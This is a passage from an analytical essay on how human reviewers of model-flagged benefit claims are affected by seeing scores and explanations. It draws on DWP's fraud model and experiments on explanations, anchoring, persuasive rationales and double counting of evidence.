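Blind review also gives an agency better data about its model, because reviewers can't inflate the model's recorded precision by copying a verdict they can't see.

The invented queue of 5,850 flagged claims shows how large this effect could be. If a blind reviewer refuses 90% of the 900 bad claims and 10% of the 4,950 honest ones, there are 1,305 refusals. An agency that, like DWP, counts every refusal as a correct flag would record a precision of 22%, when the true figure is 15%. If the reviewer instead sees the verdict and adopts it unexamined in 30% of cases, the refusals rise to about 2,669 and the recorded precision to 46%, although the model hasn't changed.

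This makes DWP's results by age more informative. Its reviewers, who could not see the score, disagreed with many of the flags on people aged 55 to 65. If they had seen "high risk" on each request, they might have refused more requests, and DWP would have had less reason to retrain the model.

Unlike flagged cases, control cases show what the model misses and set an upper limit on the reviewers' own mistakes. In the example, the reviewer refuses about 10% of control cases, although only about one in 940 breaks a rule. Even without knowing which refusals were wrong, an agency would know that the reviewer had wrongly refused no more than about 10% of honest control claims. The rate could be higher among flagged claims, which tend to look worse.

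Blinding stops the model from influencing reviewers' answers, but their own mistakes can still distort the comparison with a random sample. In the example, flagged claims are 15 times as likely as the average claim to break a rule. But the reviewer refuses 10.8% of claims in a random sample, mostly by mistake, so the agency's records would show a ratio of only about 2. DWP's figure of 2.9 could therefore understate how well its model finds fraud.

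### Keeping detection methods secret

DWP says it hides the reason for a flag from reviewers to avoid bias, but doing so also limits how many people know what triggers a flag. The department is secretive about the model in general. It left 17 fields blank in the model's public transparency record, and Trendall reports that the department says the missing details could help fraudsters.

Some agencies hide the reason for a flag so that caseworkers can't reveal it to applicants, who can try again after a refusal. If a caseworker mentions on the phone that a new address caused the flag, a fraudster could change the address and send another request that afternoon.

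This is the weakest of the arguments for blind review. Reviewers have to ask about whatever looks wrong, and an applicant who is asked "Who is E. Price?" will know that someone noticed the deposit. Agencies also routinely trust their staff with confidential information. The silence hurts honest claimants too. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people should know if an automated tool played some part in a decision about them, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a model sent the case can't tell them.

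### What deference costs

The harm from showing the verdict depends on how often reviewers adopt it without examining the case. The 30% figure used above is an assumption, but reviewers do have this tendency. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people judged two faces to be more alike when told that software had found them similar, although that information was random.

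With 30% deference, the reviewer refuses 1,485 of the 4,950 honest claims without examining them, and then wrongly refuses 10% of the remaining 3,465.

| | Blind reviewer | Reviewer who adopts the verdict in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claims wrongly refused, out of 4,950 | 495 | 1,832 |
| Violations correctly refused, out of 900 | 810 | 837 |

The agency stops 27 more violations and wrongly refuses about 1,337 more honest people, or roughly 50 for each extra violation stopped. The ratio is so high because most of the flags are wrong. In the office where 10% of claims break a rule and 9,000 of the 13,500 flags are correct, the same deference would cause 4.5 extra wrong refusals for each extra violation stopped.

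So far the reviewer has gained nothing from seeing more. A reason might help the reviewer do better in the cases that do get a proper check. Let *e₀* be the share of wrong flags that a blind reviewer upholds, and *e₁* the share that a reviewer with reasons upholds after checking. Let *d* be the share of cases in which that reviewer adopts the verdict without checking. The reviewer with reasons then upholds a share *d* + (1 − *d*)*e₁* of all wrong flags. This is smaller than *e₀* only if

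*d* < (*e₀* − *e₁*) / (1 − *e₁*)

If reasons cut the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 4% in the cases the reviewer checks, the limit on flags accepted without checking is 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or 6.25%. A reviewer who accepts more than one flag in sixteen without checking will wrongly refuse more people with reasons than without them.

Even if reviewers never made a mistake after checking, better reasons could raise that limit only to 10%, the blind reviewer's error rate. Reasons can help much more where blind reviewers make many mistakes. If reasons cut the error rate from 40% to 10%, the agency could tolerate deference in a third of cases.

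The formula counts only wrong refusals, but reasons may also help reviewers catch violations. Suppose reasons also reduce the share of violations that reviewers miss from 10% to 4%, and the agency considers a missed violation as bad as a wrong refusal. The limit then rises only to about 7.4%, because honest claims heavily outnumber violations in this queue. The calculation also assumes that reviewers are as likely to defer on a wrong flag as on a correct one. If they can tell which flags look sound and defer mainly on those, they can defer more often without doing harm.

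### What blind review misses

A model can flag a case based on information that isn't in its file. Suppose 40 requests for advances arrive in one week and name the same bank account. Each form looks fine by itself, so a blind reviewer who opens one of them pays it. The agency then records the flag as wrong, and if it retrains the model on that record, the model may learn to ignore a real fraud. Blind review produces useful labels only if the reviewer sees the relevant evidence. The agency could add the other 39 requests to the file without a score, but the reviewer could then probably guess why the case was flagged.

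The same problem makes DWP's results by age hard to interpret. Reviewers may have approved so many flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65 because the model was wrong about them, or because reviewers couldn't see what the model had detected. The refusal rates alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Blind reviewers also can't correct the system's reasoning. A reviewer who approves Dana's request records only the approval, so nobody learns that the model mistakes loans between sisters for wages. DWP relies on statistics to find such faults, but they have large gaps. It could test only age among the characteristics that equality law protects, partly because too few flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. Trendall reports that Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Statistics are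 also slow. The 2024–25 assessment came out in July 2025, more than a year after the first requests it covers, whereas reviewers who could see the reasons might notice a bad one within a week.

Control cases harm some of the people the system had already cleared. In the invented agency, 1,000 control cases would take 100 hours to review. The reviewer would wrongly refuse about 100 honest claimants and catch perhaps one violation. An agency can reduce this harm by having a second person check every refusal of a control case, but only if that person doesn't tell the first reviewer which cases were controls.

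Reviewers may also work out where a case came from. A forensic laboratory in Houston hid invented test cases among real ones to check its analysts' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that analysts recognised 51 of the 901 test cases they completed by the end of 2018, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's. In the drugs section they recognised 31 of 284. DWP's control cases are real requests, so they shouldn't contain such clues. But its reviewers can read on the government's website that some of their cases come from a model, and they may notice an unusually high number of people over 55 in the queue. A reviewer who guesses that a request is flagged, and doesn't know how often the flags are wrong, may treat it more harshly than one who had been told.

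## Do explanations help reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

In most experiments, reviewers who could already see a system's verdict or score did not make better decisions when they also got an explanation. Some explanations saved them time. A few helped reviewers notice that the system was wrong, mostly when checking the explanation took far less work than redoing the whole case.

A reviewer can save time and decide more accurately without catching wrong flags. Suppose 90% of an agency's flags are correct. A reviewer who refuses every flagged claim without opening the file will be fast and 90% accurate, but will never catch a wrong flag. Dana's flag is wrong, so she needs a reviewer who catches such errors.

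Most experiments give one group of reviewers the system's score and another group the score with reasons. This can show whether reasons help reviewers who already see the score, but not whether those reviewers do better than reviewers who see neither, which would require a third group.

### Fraud analysts and real purchases

The experiments closest to a benefits queue used analysts who review purchases for fraud. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, asked three professionals to approve or decline purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model was uncertain about these purchases, so they were closer to deferrals than to accusations. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, such as the shipping address and the customer's history. In the next stage they also saw the model's score, and after that an explanation as well. The explanation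 listed the six factors that had moved the score most, with red for those that pointed towards fraud and green for those that pointed away from it. The team calculated these feature attributions with three common methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter.

The analysts were right 62% of the time with the purchase details alone, 51% when they also saw the score, and 57% to 60% when they saw both the score and an explanation. The score cut their average time from 60 seconds to 45, and with an explanation as well they took 43 to 50. They declined 20% of the legitimate purchases when they saw the score without an explanation, and 10% to 13% when they saw both. None of the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant, though the drop in wrongly declined purchases would be large if it were real.

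Half of the purchases in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than the analysts were used to. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a more realistic version with the same three analysts. In this version, 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue. Dana's queue happens to have the same precision. The analysts judged 500 purchases in each condition and could pass doubtful ones to a senior colleague. The team also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed factors picked at random, and the other listed details that could not matter, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

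| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Legitimate purchases declined | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 18.7% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 82.2% | 12.0% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and a real explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 8.0–12.1% | 38.4–40.5% | 58–67 seconds |
| Details, score and random factors | 82.7% | 10.0% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
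| Details, score and irrelevant factors | 81.2% | 9.5% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

The real explanations slowed the analysts down without making them more accurate. Analysts tended to decline fewer legitimate purchases when they had an explanation, but this also happened with the fake explanations, so the content was probably not the cause. The cause may have been the order of the stages. All three analysts went through them in the same order, with the fake explanations last, and approved more purchases as they went along. An analyst who approves more purchases will decline fewer legitimate ones and miss more fraud, which is the pattern in the table.

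Accuracy is a poor guide here, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time. The team therefore estimated how much revenue the retailer lost through wrong decisions. It counted a missed fraud as costing three times the value of the purchase, because of card fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. It counted a wrongly declined purchase as costing 0.8 times its value, partly because the customer might pay with another card. The retailer lost an estimated 8.9% of its possible revenue when analysts had the score alone and 9.7% to 11.6% when they had a real explanation, but the difference was not significant. A benefits agency would need different weights, because Dana can't get her rent money elsewhere if the agency wrongly withholds her benefits.

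The score itself saved an average of 28 seconds per purchase, mostly because analysts sent fewer purchases to a senior colleague (2.2% instead of 5.9%). The averages in the table include an assumed ten minutes for each purchase sent on this way.

The two experiments gave conflicting results on blind review. In the first, the score made the analysts less accurate, although the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08). In the second, it made them more accurate, and they declined fewer legitimate purchases without missing more fraud. The second result deserves more weight because the mix of cases was realistic. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have done worse in the earlier experiment because they expected fraud to be less common. But the analysts always saw the score after practising without it, and there were only three of them. The result shows that blind review isn't automatically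 safer, since a score can sometimes help reviewers clear honest people.

The analysts said they were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 27% to 36% with a real explanation, but they were not right more often with an explanation. In interviews afterwards, they suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so that the important details stood out and they would not have to scan the whole transaction.

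### Students checking alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether explanations help people judge if a model's prediction is correct, which is the judgment a reviewer makes about a flag. In the experiment, 102 undergraduates checked a model's predictions that particular people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten cases with the model's confidence score, then the same ten with a SHAP explanation added. They were right 59% of the time without the explanation and 61% with it, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of five points or more. Some students may have repeated their first answers, which would make any effect look smaller.

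In a second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, checked a model's predictions of school mathematics results. This time each person saw some cases with explanations and different cases without them. The team again found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort. The data on time taken were too irregular to support a conclusion.

The explanations did change what people looked at. In one case, 11 of the 29 people who had an explanation mentioned the pupil's absences in their reasoning, compared with 2 of the 20 who had none. But pointing out a fact doesn't help reviewers much if they still can't tell whether it justifies the flag.

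### Moderators and the words that break the rule

Professional moderators saved time with one kind of explanation. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) gave 25 Snapchat moderators 2,400 posts each and told them that every post had been reported as potentially harmful. A third of the posts had no explanation, a third came with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third had tagged phrases, with one marked, for example, as the group under attack and another as a dehumanising comparison.

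Moderators spent about 18 seconds on a post. The rule text made no difference to this, but the tags saved 1.3 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 22 minutes over five hours of work. Nine moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts, before they had got used to material that differed from their usual work.

Moderators were no more accurate with either kind of explanation. A tenth of the posts broke no rule, and the researchers gave these misleading explanations. In some of them, the writer was rejecting an insult, and the researchers had removed the tag that showed this. Another tenth broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. Moderators judged both groups about as well as they judged similar posts without an explanation. The false tags did not mislead them, but the tags did not help them catch more wrong flags either.

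In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the tags consistently, but only 8% said the same about the rule text. Most had looked at the rule only when in doubt. A tag shows moderators where to look, while naming a rule adds little because experienced moderators already know the rules.

These results come from unusually good explanations. People wrote the tags because the best available model was too unreliable. The flags were also correct 90% of the time. In a queue like Dana's, where most flags are wrong, the tags would more often point to something innocent.

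### When the system is wrong

An explanation can make people better at some cases and worse at others without changing their average accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, many of whom failed a screening test, to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or to answer law school entrance exam questions. They chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly would not be the best strategy. Everyone with AI help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or sentences for the reviews and a short argument for the exam questions.

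On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with explanations that highlighted words supporting the AI's answer. On the other tasks, explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy, even when people wrote the explanations.

But on the beer reviews and exam questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percentage points. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, so the researchers think participants may have learned to rely on the AI less.

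An explanation that makes no difference to average accuracy in an experiment may still do harm in Dana's queue, where most flags are wrong. Suppose it makes people 2 points more accurate when the system is right and 10 points less accurate when it is wrong. If the system is right 84% of the time, the two effects almost cancel out, and an experiment would find no difference. But only 900 of the 5,850 flags in Dana's queue are correct, so the same trade-off would lead the agency to stop 18 more violations and refuse 495 more honest claims. Reviewers might grow wary of a system that is usually wrong, which would reduce the harm.

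Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a model with an obvious fault. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw a heatmap of the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on.

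The researchers also deliberately trained some models to be biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. Biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps, and still lowered it by 9.1 points with heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

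The small improvement with heatmaps was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the trial can't rule out that heatmaps undid more than half of the damage. But the heatmaps clearly did not enable most clinicians to recognise the bias. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand what an explanation means. A doctor looking for pneumonia would have to realise that a bright patch over the bones meant the model was picking up the patient's age.

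Other medical experiments also found that most of the benefit came from the AI's verdict. Gomez, Breininger and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, asked 87 optometrists how urgently patients needed a specialist. Their accuracy rose from 50.8% to 59.9% with AI advice that was right in 80% of cases. They agreed with the advice about as often whether or not it came with an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of the field, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the further gain was not significant.

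### Pooled results, old and new

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The two together tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer who has Dana's bank statement and time to phone her can probably judge her claim more accurately than the scoring system can, so her agency has a reasonable chance of benefiting from using both.

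The average combines results for heatmaps, highlighted words and lists of factors, in tasks from medicine to hotel reviews, so some explanations may help while others do harm. Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to test which kinds of explanation work with which kinds of AI.

Almost all of that research predates the generative models that now write explanations in ordinary language. An update by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the results. The findings were more encouraging, with people gaining more from AI when it provided an explanation (*p* = 0.002). Newer explanations may well be more useful, since a language model can discuss the facts of a particular case instead of listing weights.

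However, the finding compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they treat the result as a lead for future experiments. The result also measures improvement over people working alone. If the AI is good, people can improve simply by following it more often, including when it is wrong. The finding is good evidence that explanations accompany better performance with current AI, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch more wrong flags.

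### The cost of checking

According to the best account, an explanation helps reviewers when checking it is much easier than redoing the case. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* to explain overreliance, which means accepting a system's verdict when it is wrong. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as the case itself, many people will skip the check and accept the verdict.

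A simple formula captures the choice. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the verdict is wrong, *B* what the reviewer gains by catching the mistake, and *c* the effort of checking. The check is worth making if

*pB* > *c*

A good reason lowers *c*. Telling reviewers the system's precision can raise *p*. A reviewer who believes that only 10% of flags are wrong will put in little effort, but one who knows that 85% are wrong should be willing to put in more than eight times as much.

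The researchers tested their account by asking 731 people across five studies to find the right exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI. Each maze had four exits, and the AI chose the right one 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but not on small or medium ones. People also got more answers right on the largest mazes. When the AI gave its route in words instead ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers as much as they did with no explanation, because following the words was hard work. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried it. People also accepted fewer wrong answers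 when each correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

This account fits many of the other results. The fraud analysts had to read the purchase details anyway, so a list of six factors gave them more to read. The moderators' tags were on the words they needed to judge, which saved them some searching. Testing an argument for one answer to a law school question takes about as much thought as working out the answer. Interpreting a heatmap takes much longer than looking at it.

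A maze is also easier to check than most real cases. The explanation is a route, and a person can tell for certain whether it is right by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Few reasons for suspecting a benefit claim can be checked so conclusively.

In Dana's case, suppose the screen shows "£550 from E. Price on the March bank statement, not included in declared wages". The reviewer can find the deposit in under a minute. This confirms that Dana received the money, but not that it was wages, since it could also be a gift or a loan. The only remaining question is what the money was for, and Dana can answer that by phone.

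Now suppose the screen lists ten weighted factors, including a new address (+0.05). The reviewer can confirm that the address is new but not that it deserves that weight. Even if all ten factors are accurate, Dana's claim may still be honest. Checking all ten at 40 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes, and the reviewer has only six for the whole claim. A busy reviewer would do better to ignore the list and read the file, but might accept the score instead.

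One experiment fits the account less well. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, had people check statements about confidentiality agreements against the agreements. Neither highlights nor examples from the model's training data improved decisions beyond what people achieved with the model's answer and its confidence, even though the agreements are long and highlighting the relevant passages should have saved a lot of work.

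The design may explain part of this. Participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each case, which was meant to make them think carefully. If this worked, there was less overreliance for explanations to reduce. Also, one of the possible answers was that the contract didn't mention something, which highlights can't easily show. A benefits reviewer would have the same difficulty when a case is flagged for a missing document.

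The researchers were also surprised to find that the explanations still pointed to the correct evidence in cases where the model was likely to be wrong. Dana's flag likewise points to the right evidence, the deposit, but the model's conclusion about it is wrong. A reviewer could use the pointer to the deposit without seeing that conclusion.

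## How can an explanation bias the reviewer?

An explanation biases reviewers when it makes them more or less willing to accept a verdict without helping them tell whether the verdict is right. The rationale on Dana's claim could easily do this, because all it adds to the figures in her file is a guess about a second job. A reviewer who reads it learns nothing about the £550 that isn't already in the file, but will probably become more suspicious of Dana.

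Most of the biases researchers have found push reviewers towards the system's verdict, but some push them away from it, even when it is correct.

### Looking only where the system points

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of AI-suggested ratings. The researchers deliberately made the suggestion wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

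Those suggestions gave a verdict without a reason. A reason can also narrow the reviewer's search by pointing to a place to look. The same paper cites research on software that prompts radiologists about possible cancers. When the prompts were wrong, radiologists missed cancers they had spotted without the software.

A reviewer who reads "possible undeclared income" will go straight to Dana's deposits. This saves time and does no harm if only the deposits matter. But a reviewer with six minutes may spend them all on the bank statement and never open the payslip, which confirms that the bakery paid Dana exactly what she declared.

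### A story that fits the facts

A second job would explain the £550 perfectly, but so would a loan or a gift. A story can fit the facts without being true, but people tend to find such stories convincing. In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) ran an experiment in which some participants offered explanations of a set of facts to try to change how others interpreted them. How well an explanation fitted the facts strongly affected how persuasive it was. The participants who wrote the explanations expected this and tailored them to the facts.

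A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any decision. If the agency asked it to justify paying Dana, it could write an equally fluent paragraph about families helping each other with the rent. The reviewer sees only the paragraph that supports the flag, so they have nothing to compare it with.

The paragraph is also one-sided. Dana's surname is Price and the money came from E. Price, which suggests a relative, but the rationale leaves this out. A list of factors can have the same fault. Suppose another claimant's score rises by 0.30 because of two deposits and falls by 0.06 because she has reported her wages accurately for four years. A screen that lists only "reasons for this flag" would show the deposits and omit the accurate reporting. Every item could be accurate, and the reviewer would still get a less favorable picture of the claimant than the full set of factors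 gives.

### Reasons with nothing in them

A placebo explanation looks like a reason but contains no useful information. The fraud analysts who saw randomly chosen factors made much the same decisions as those who saw real ones, so they may have been responding to little more than the presence of a list. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (Yacoby, Green and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which explanations increased people's trust in an algorithm even when they did not accurately describe how the algorithm worked.

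A story can influence people even after they learn it is irrelevant. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, asked 1,500 people to estimate what percentage of analysts had rated an invented company positively. Participants saw one analyst's opinion, either alone or with a short supporting story. Some then learned that the opinion and the story were about a different company, so they should have ignored both. Their estimates still shifted by about 1 percentage point after the opinion alone and by 4.2 points after the opinion with a story. People were also more confident after a false story, although their estimates were further from the right answer.

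Stories written in neutral language had no such effect. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said the story had not influenced them, so asking reviewers whether a rationale swayed them is not a reliable test.

Suppose Dana's reviewer phones her and learns about the loan. The suggestion of a second job no longer holds, but the reviewer may remain somewhat suspicious. In the experiment this effect was small, about three points on a 100-point scale, so in a benefits queue it would probably matter only in close cases.

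### A field experiment with written rationales

Reviewers who read a rationale also see a verdict, and the verdict may influence them more than the rationale does. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment that separated the two effects. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology programme that funds startups working on social problems. Its staff screen out about half of applications before outside judges see the rest.

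In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 real applications to a health competition. Seventy-two of them were Solve staff, judges or affiliates, and the rest were mostly students. They passed or rejected each application on five criteria, with a timer set to two and a half minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4 had already assessed the applications and recommended passing 20 and rejecting 28. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design in detail.

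Each evaluator worked, in random order, under two of three conditions: no AI recommendation, the AI's verdict on each criterion, and the same verdicts with a written rationale of around 200 words.

The 2025 abstract reports as its main result that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations. This is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. In the earlier version, evaluators without AI reached the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, and those who saw only its verdict did so 73% of the time. The relative increase was therefore about 35%, whereas a relative increase of 19% would have brought agreement only to 64%.

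| How often evaluators made the decision the AI recommended | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejecting on factual grounds | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| AI recommended rejecting on grounds of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The verdict accounts for 19 points of the rise in agreement and the rationale for only 2 more. The rationale made no difference when the AI recommended passing an application, and no significant difference when the AI recommended rejecting one on a factual ground, such as the lack of a prototype. But when the rejection depended on judgment, such as whether the application was worth a judge's time, the rationale raised agreement by a further 12 points (*p* = 0.006). The effect of AI advice on these rejections was similar for experts and non-experts.

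A likely reason is that evaluators could check factual grounds in the application, such as whether there was a prototype. They could not look up whether an idea was good enough, so a well-written argument had more influence on that judgment. Records of mouse clicks give this some support. When evaluators had a rationale for a factual rejection, those who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. However, they may have clicked more because they already doubted the AI.

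The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. According to the 2025 abstract, both groups with AI did better than evaluators without it, but adding a rationale brought no improvement over the bare verdict. Other versions of the paper report somewhat different results. In the earlier version, evaluators did better with the bare verdict than with either no AI or a verdict and rationale. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes what appears to be a newer version, in which bare verdicts improved decisions but rationales did not, and rationales led evaluators to reject many more proposals that an expert panel thought should go forward. It is therefore fairly clear that the bare verdict helped and the rationale added nothing useful, but it is uncertain whether evaluators with a rationale did better than those without AI.

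### From competitions to benefit claims

Screening applications for a competition has much in common with reviewing benefit claims. In both, people work quickly through written files, and a rejection can end the applicant's chances. Benefit rules also mix questions of fact, such as whether Dana received £550, with questions that are partly a matter of judgment, such as whether two people who share a flat live as a couple. If the result carries over, a written rationale would most influence decisions that involve judgment, which are also the hardest for a claimant to disprove.

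A benefits fraud queue might be more vulnerable in one respect, because every case in it was flagged on suspicion and so every rationale is an argument against the claimant. The AI that screened applications recommended passing 42% of them, and the rationale had no effect on how often evaluators followed its advice to pass.

On the other hand, a benefits reviewer can phone the claimant or ask for a document, while the evaluators had two and a half minutes and only the application. Many were students who had received 12 minutes of training beforehand. Whether an idea deserves a second look also has no factual answer, so the researchers had to measure quality by the opinions of other experts. An experienced caseworker checking wages against a payslip has a much stronger basis for disagreeing with a rationale.

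*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the research by the technology company Okoone, says the researchers suggest that written rationales could be useful in fraud detection and compliance screening, where an organisation may want its staff to be cautious. This makes sense for a bank that can hold a suspicious payment for an hour with little inconvenience to the customer. But a benefits reviewer who refuses more claims protects only the agency's money, and in Dana's queue most of the extra refusals would fall on honest people.

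### Counting the same fact twice

A written reason can lead a reviewer to count the same deposit twice, once when reading the bank statement and once when reading the reason. In the office where 10% of claims break a rule, the odds of a violation start at 1 to 9, and an unexplained deposit triples them.

Counted once: 1/9 × 3 = 3/9, a 25% chance of a violation

Counted twice: 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 9/9, a 50% chance of a violation

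If the rationale mentions "deposits above declared wages" and then adds that "the pattern suggests a second job", a careless reviewer might count the deposit a third time and raise the estimate to 75%, even though the only thing known about the claimant is still one unexplained deposit.

Experienced professionals make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probability for each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

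The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. They did better with its prediction when it was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own view and harmed those who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, did improve their diagnoses.

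To explain this, the researchers modeled how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. In the model that fit the data best, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

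A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight still gains something from it, but one who counts the same evidence twice can do worse than with no advice. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks pneumonia is slightly more likely than not. The AI has picked up the same shadow and also puts the chance slightly above half. If the radiologist takes this as confirmation and becomes sure of the diagnosis, the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

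Underweighting is consistent with the mammogram experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. That experiment measured how much harm wrong suggestions did, and anyone who gives advice any weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. To tell whether people rely on a system too much overall, researchers also need to know how much good advice people fail to use. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight, in an experiment where the advice came in words instead of probabilities.

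In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) worked out mathematically when double counting does more harm than the AI's advice does good. This depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. With little overlap, the advice helps even people who treat it as entirely independent of what they already know. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, while advice from a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, people decide better without the AI's advice, however good the AI is, though a good enough AI deciding alone would do better than they would.

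Dana's rationale overlaps almost completely with her file, because everything it mentions is on the form or the bank statement. A note that 40 requests for advances list the same bank account overlaps very little, because no reviewer could learn this from a single request. By this reasoning, the note is much safer to show. However, the mathematics doesn't account for the reviewer's time, and even a rationale that overlaps completely with the file could save the reviewer a search through three months of transactions.

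The AI in the radiology experiment gave probabilities without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons make double counting more or less common. They could do either. A score of 0.31 doesn't show that it depends on the £550 deposit, so a reviewer who then finds the deposit will naturally treat it as new evidence. A short reason such as "£550 from E. Price" reveals the overlap, and an alert reviewer can allow for it. A fluent paragraph about a second job reveals it too, but may sound more like the opinion of a colleague who has looked into the case.

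### Dismissing a sound reason

A reason can also lead reviewers to reject a verdict they should have accepted, or to learn nothing from an explanation that could have helped. Yacoby and colleagues saw something like this when they interviewed eight American judges who regularly used the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores defendants on how likely they are to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Local rules then turn the scores into a recommendation, which ranges from simple release to much stricter conditions.

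The judges thought aloud while deciding the cases of invented defendants. After each decision, the researchers showed them counterfactual explanations, which list small changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the tool's recommendation. A judge might learn that one more missed court date would have led to stricter conditions. The researchers hoped this would show judges how sensitive the tool was and help them decide how far to trust it.

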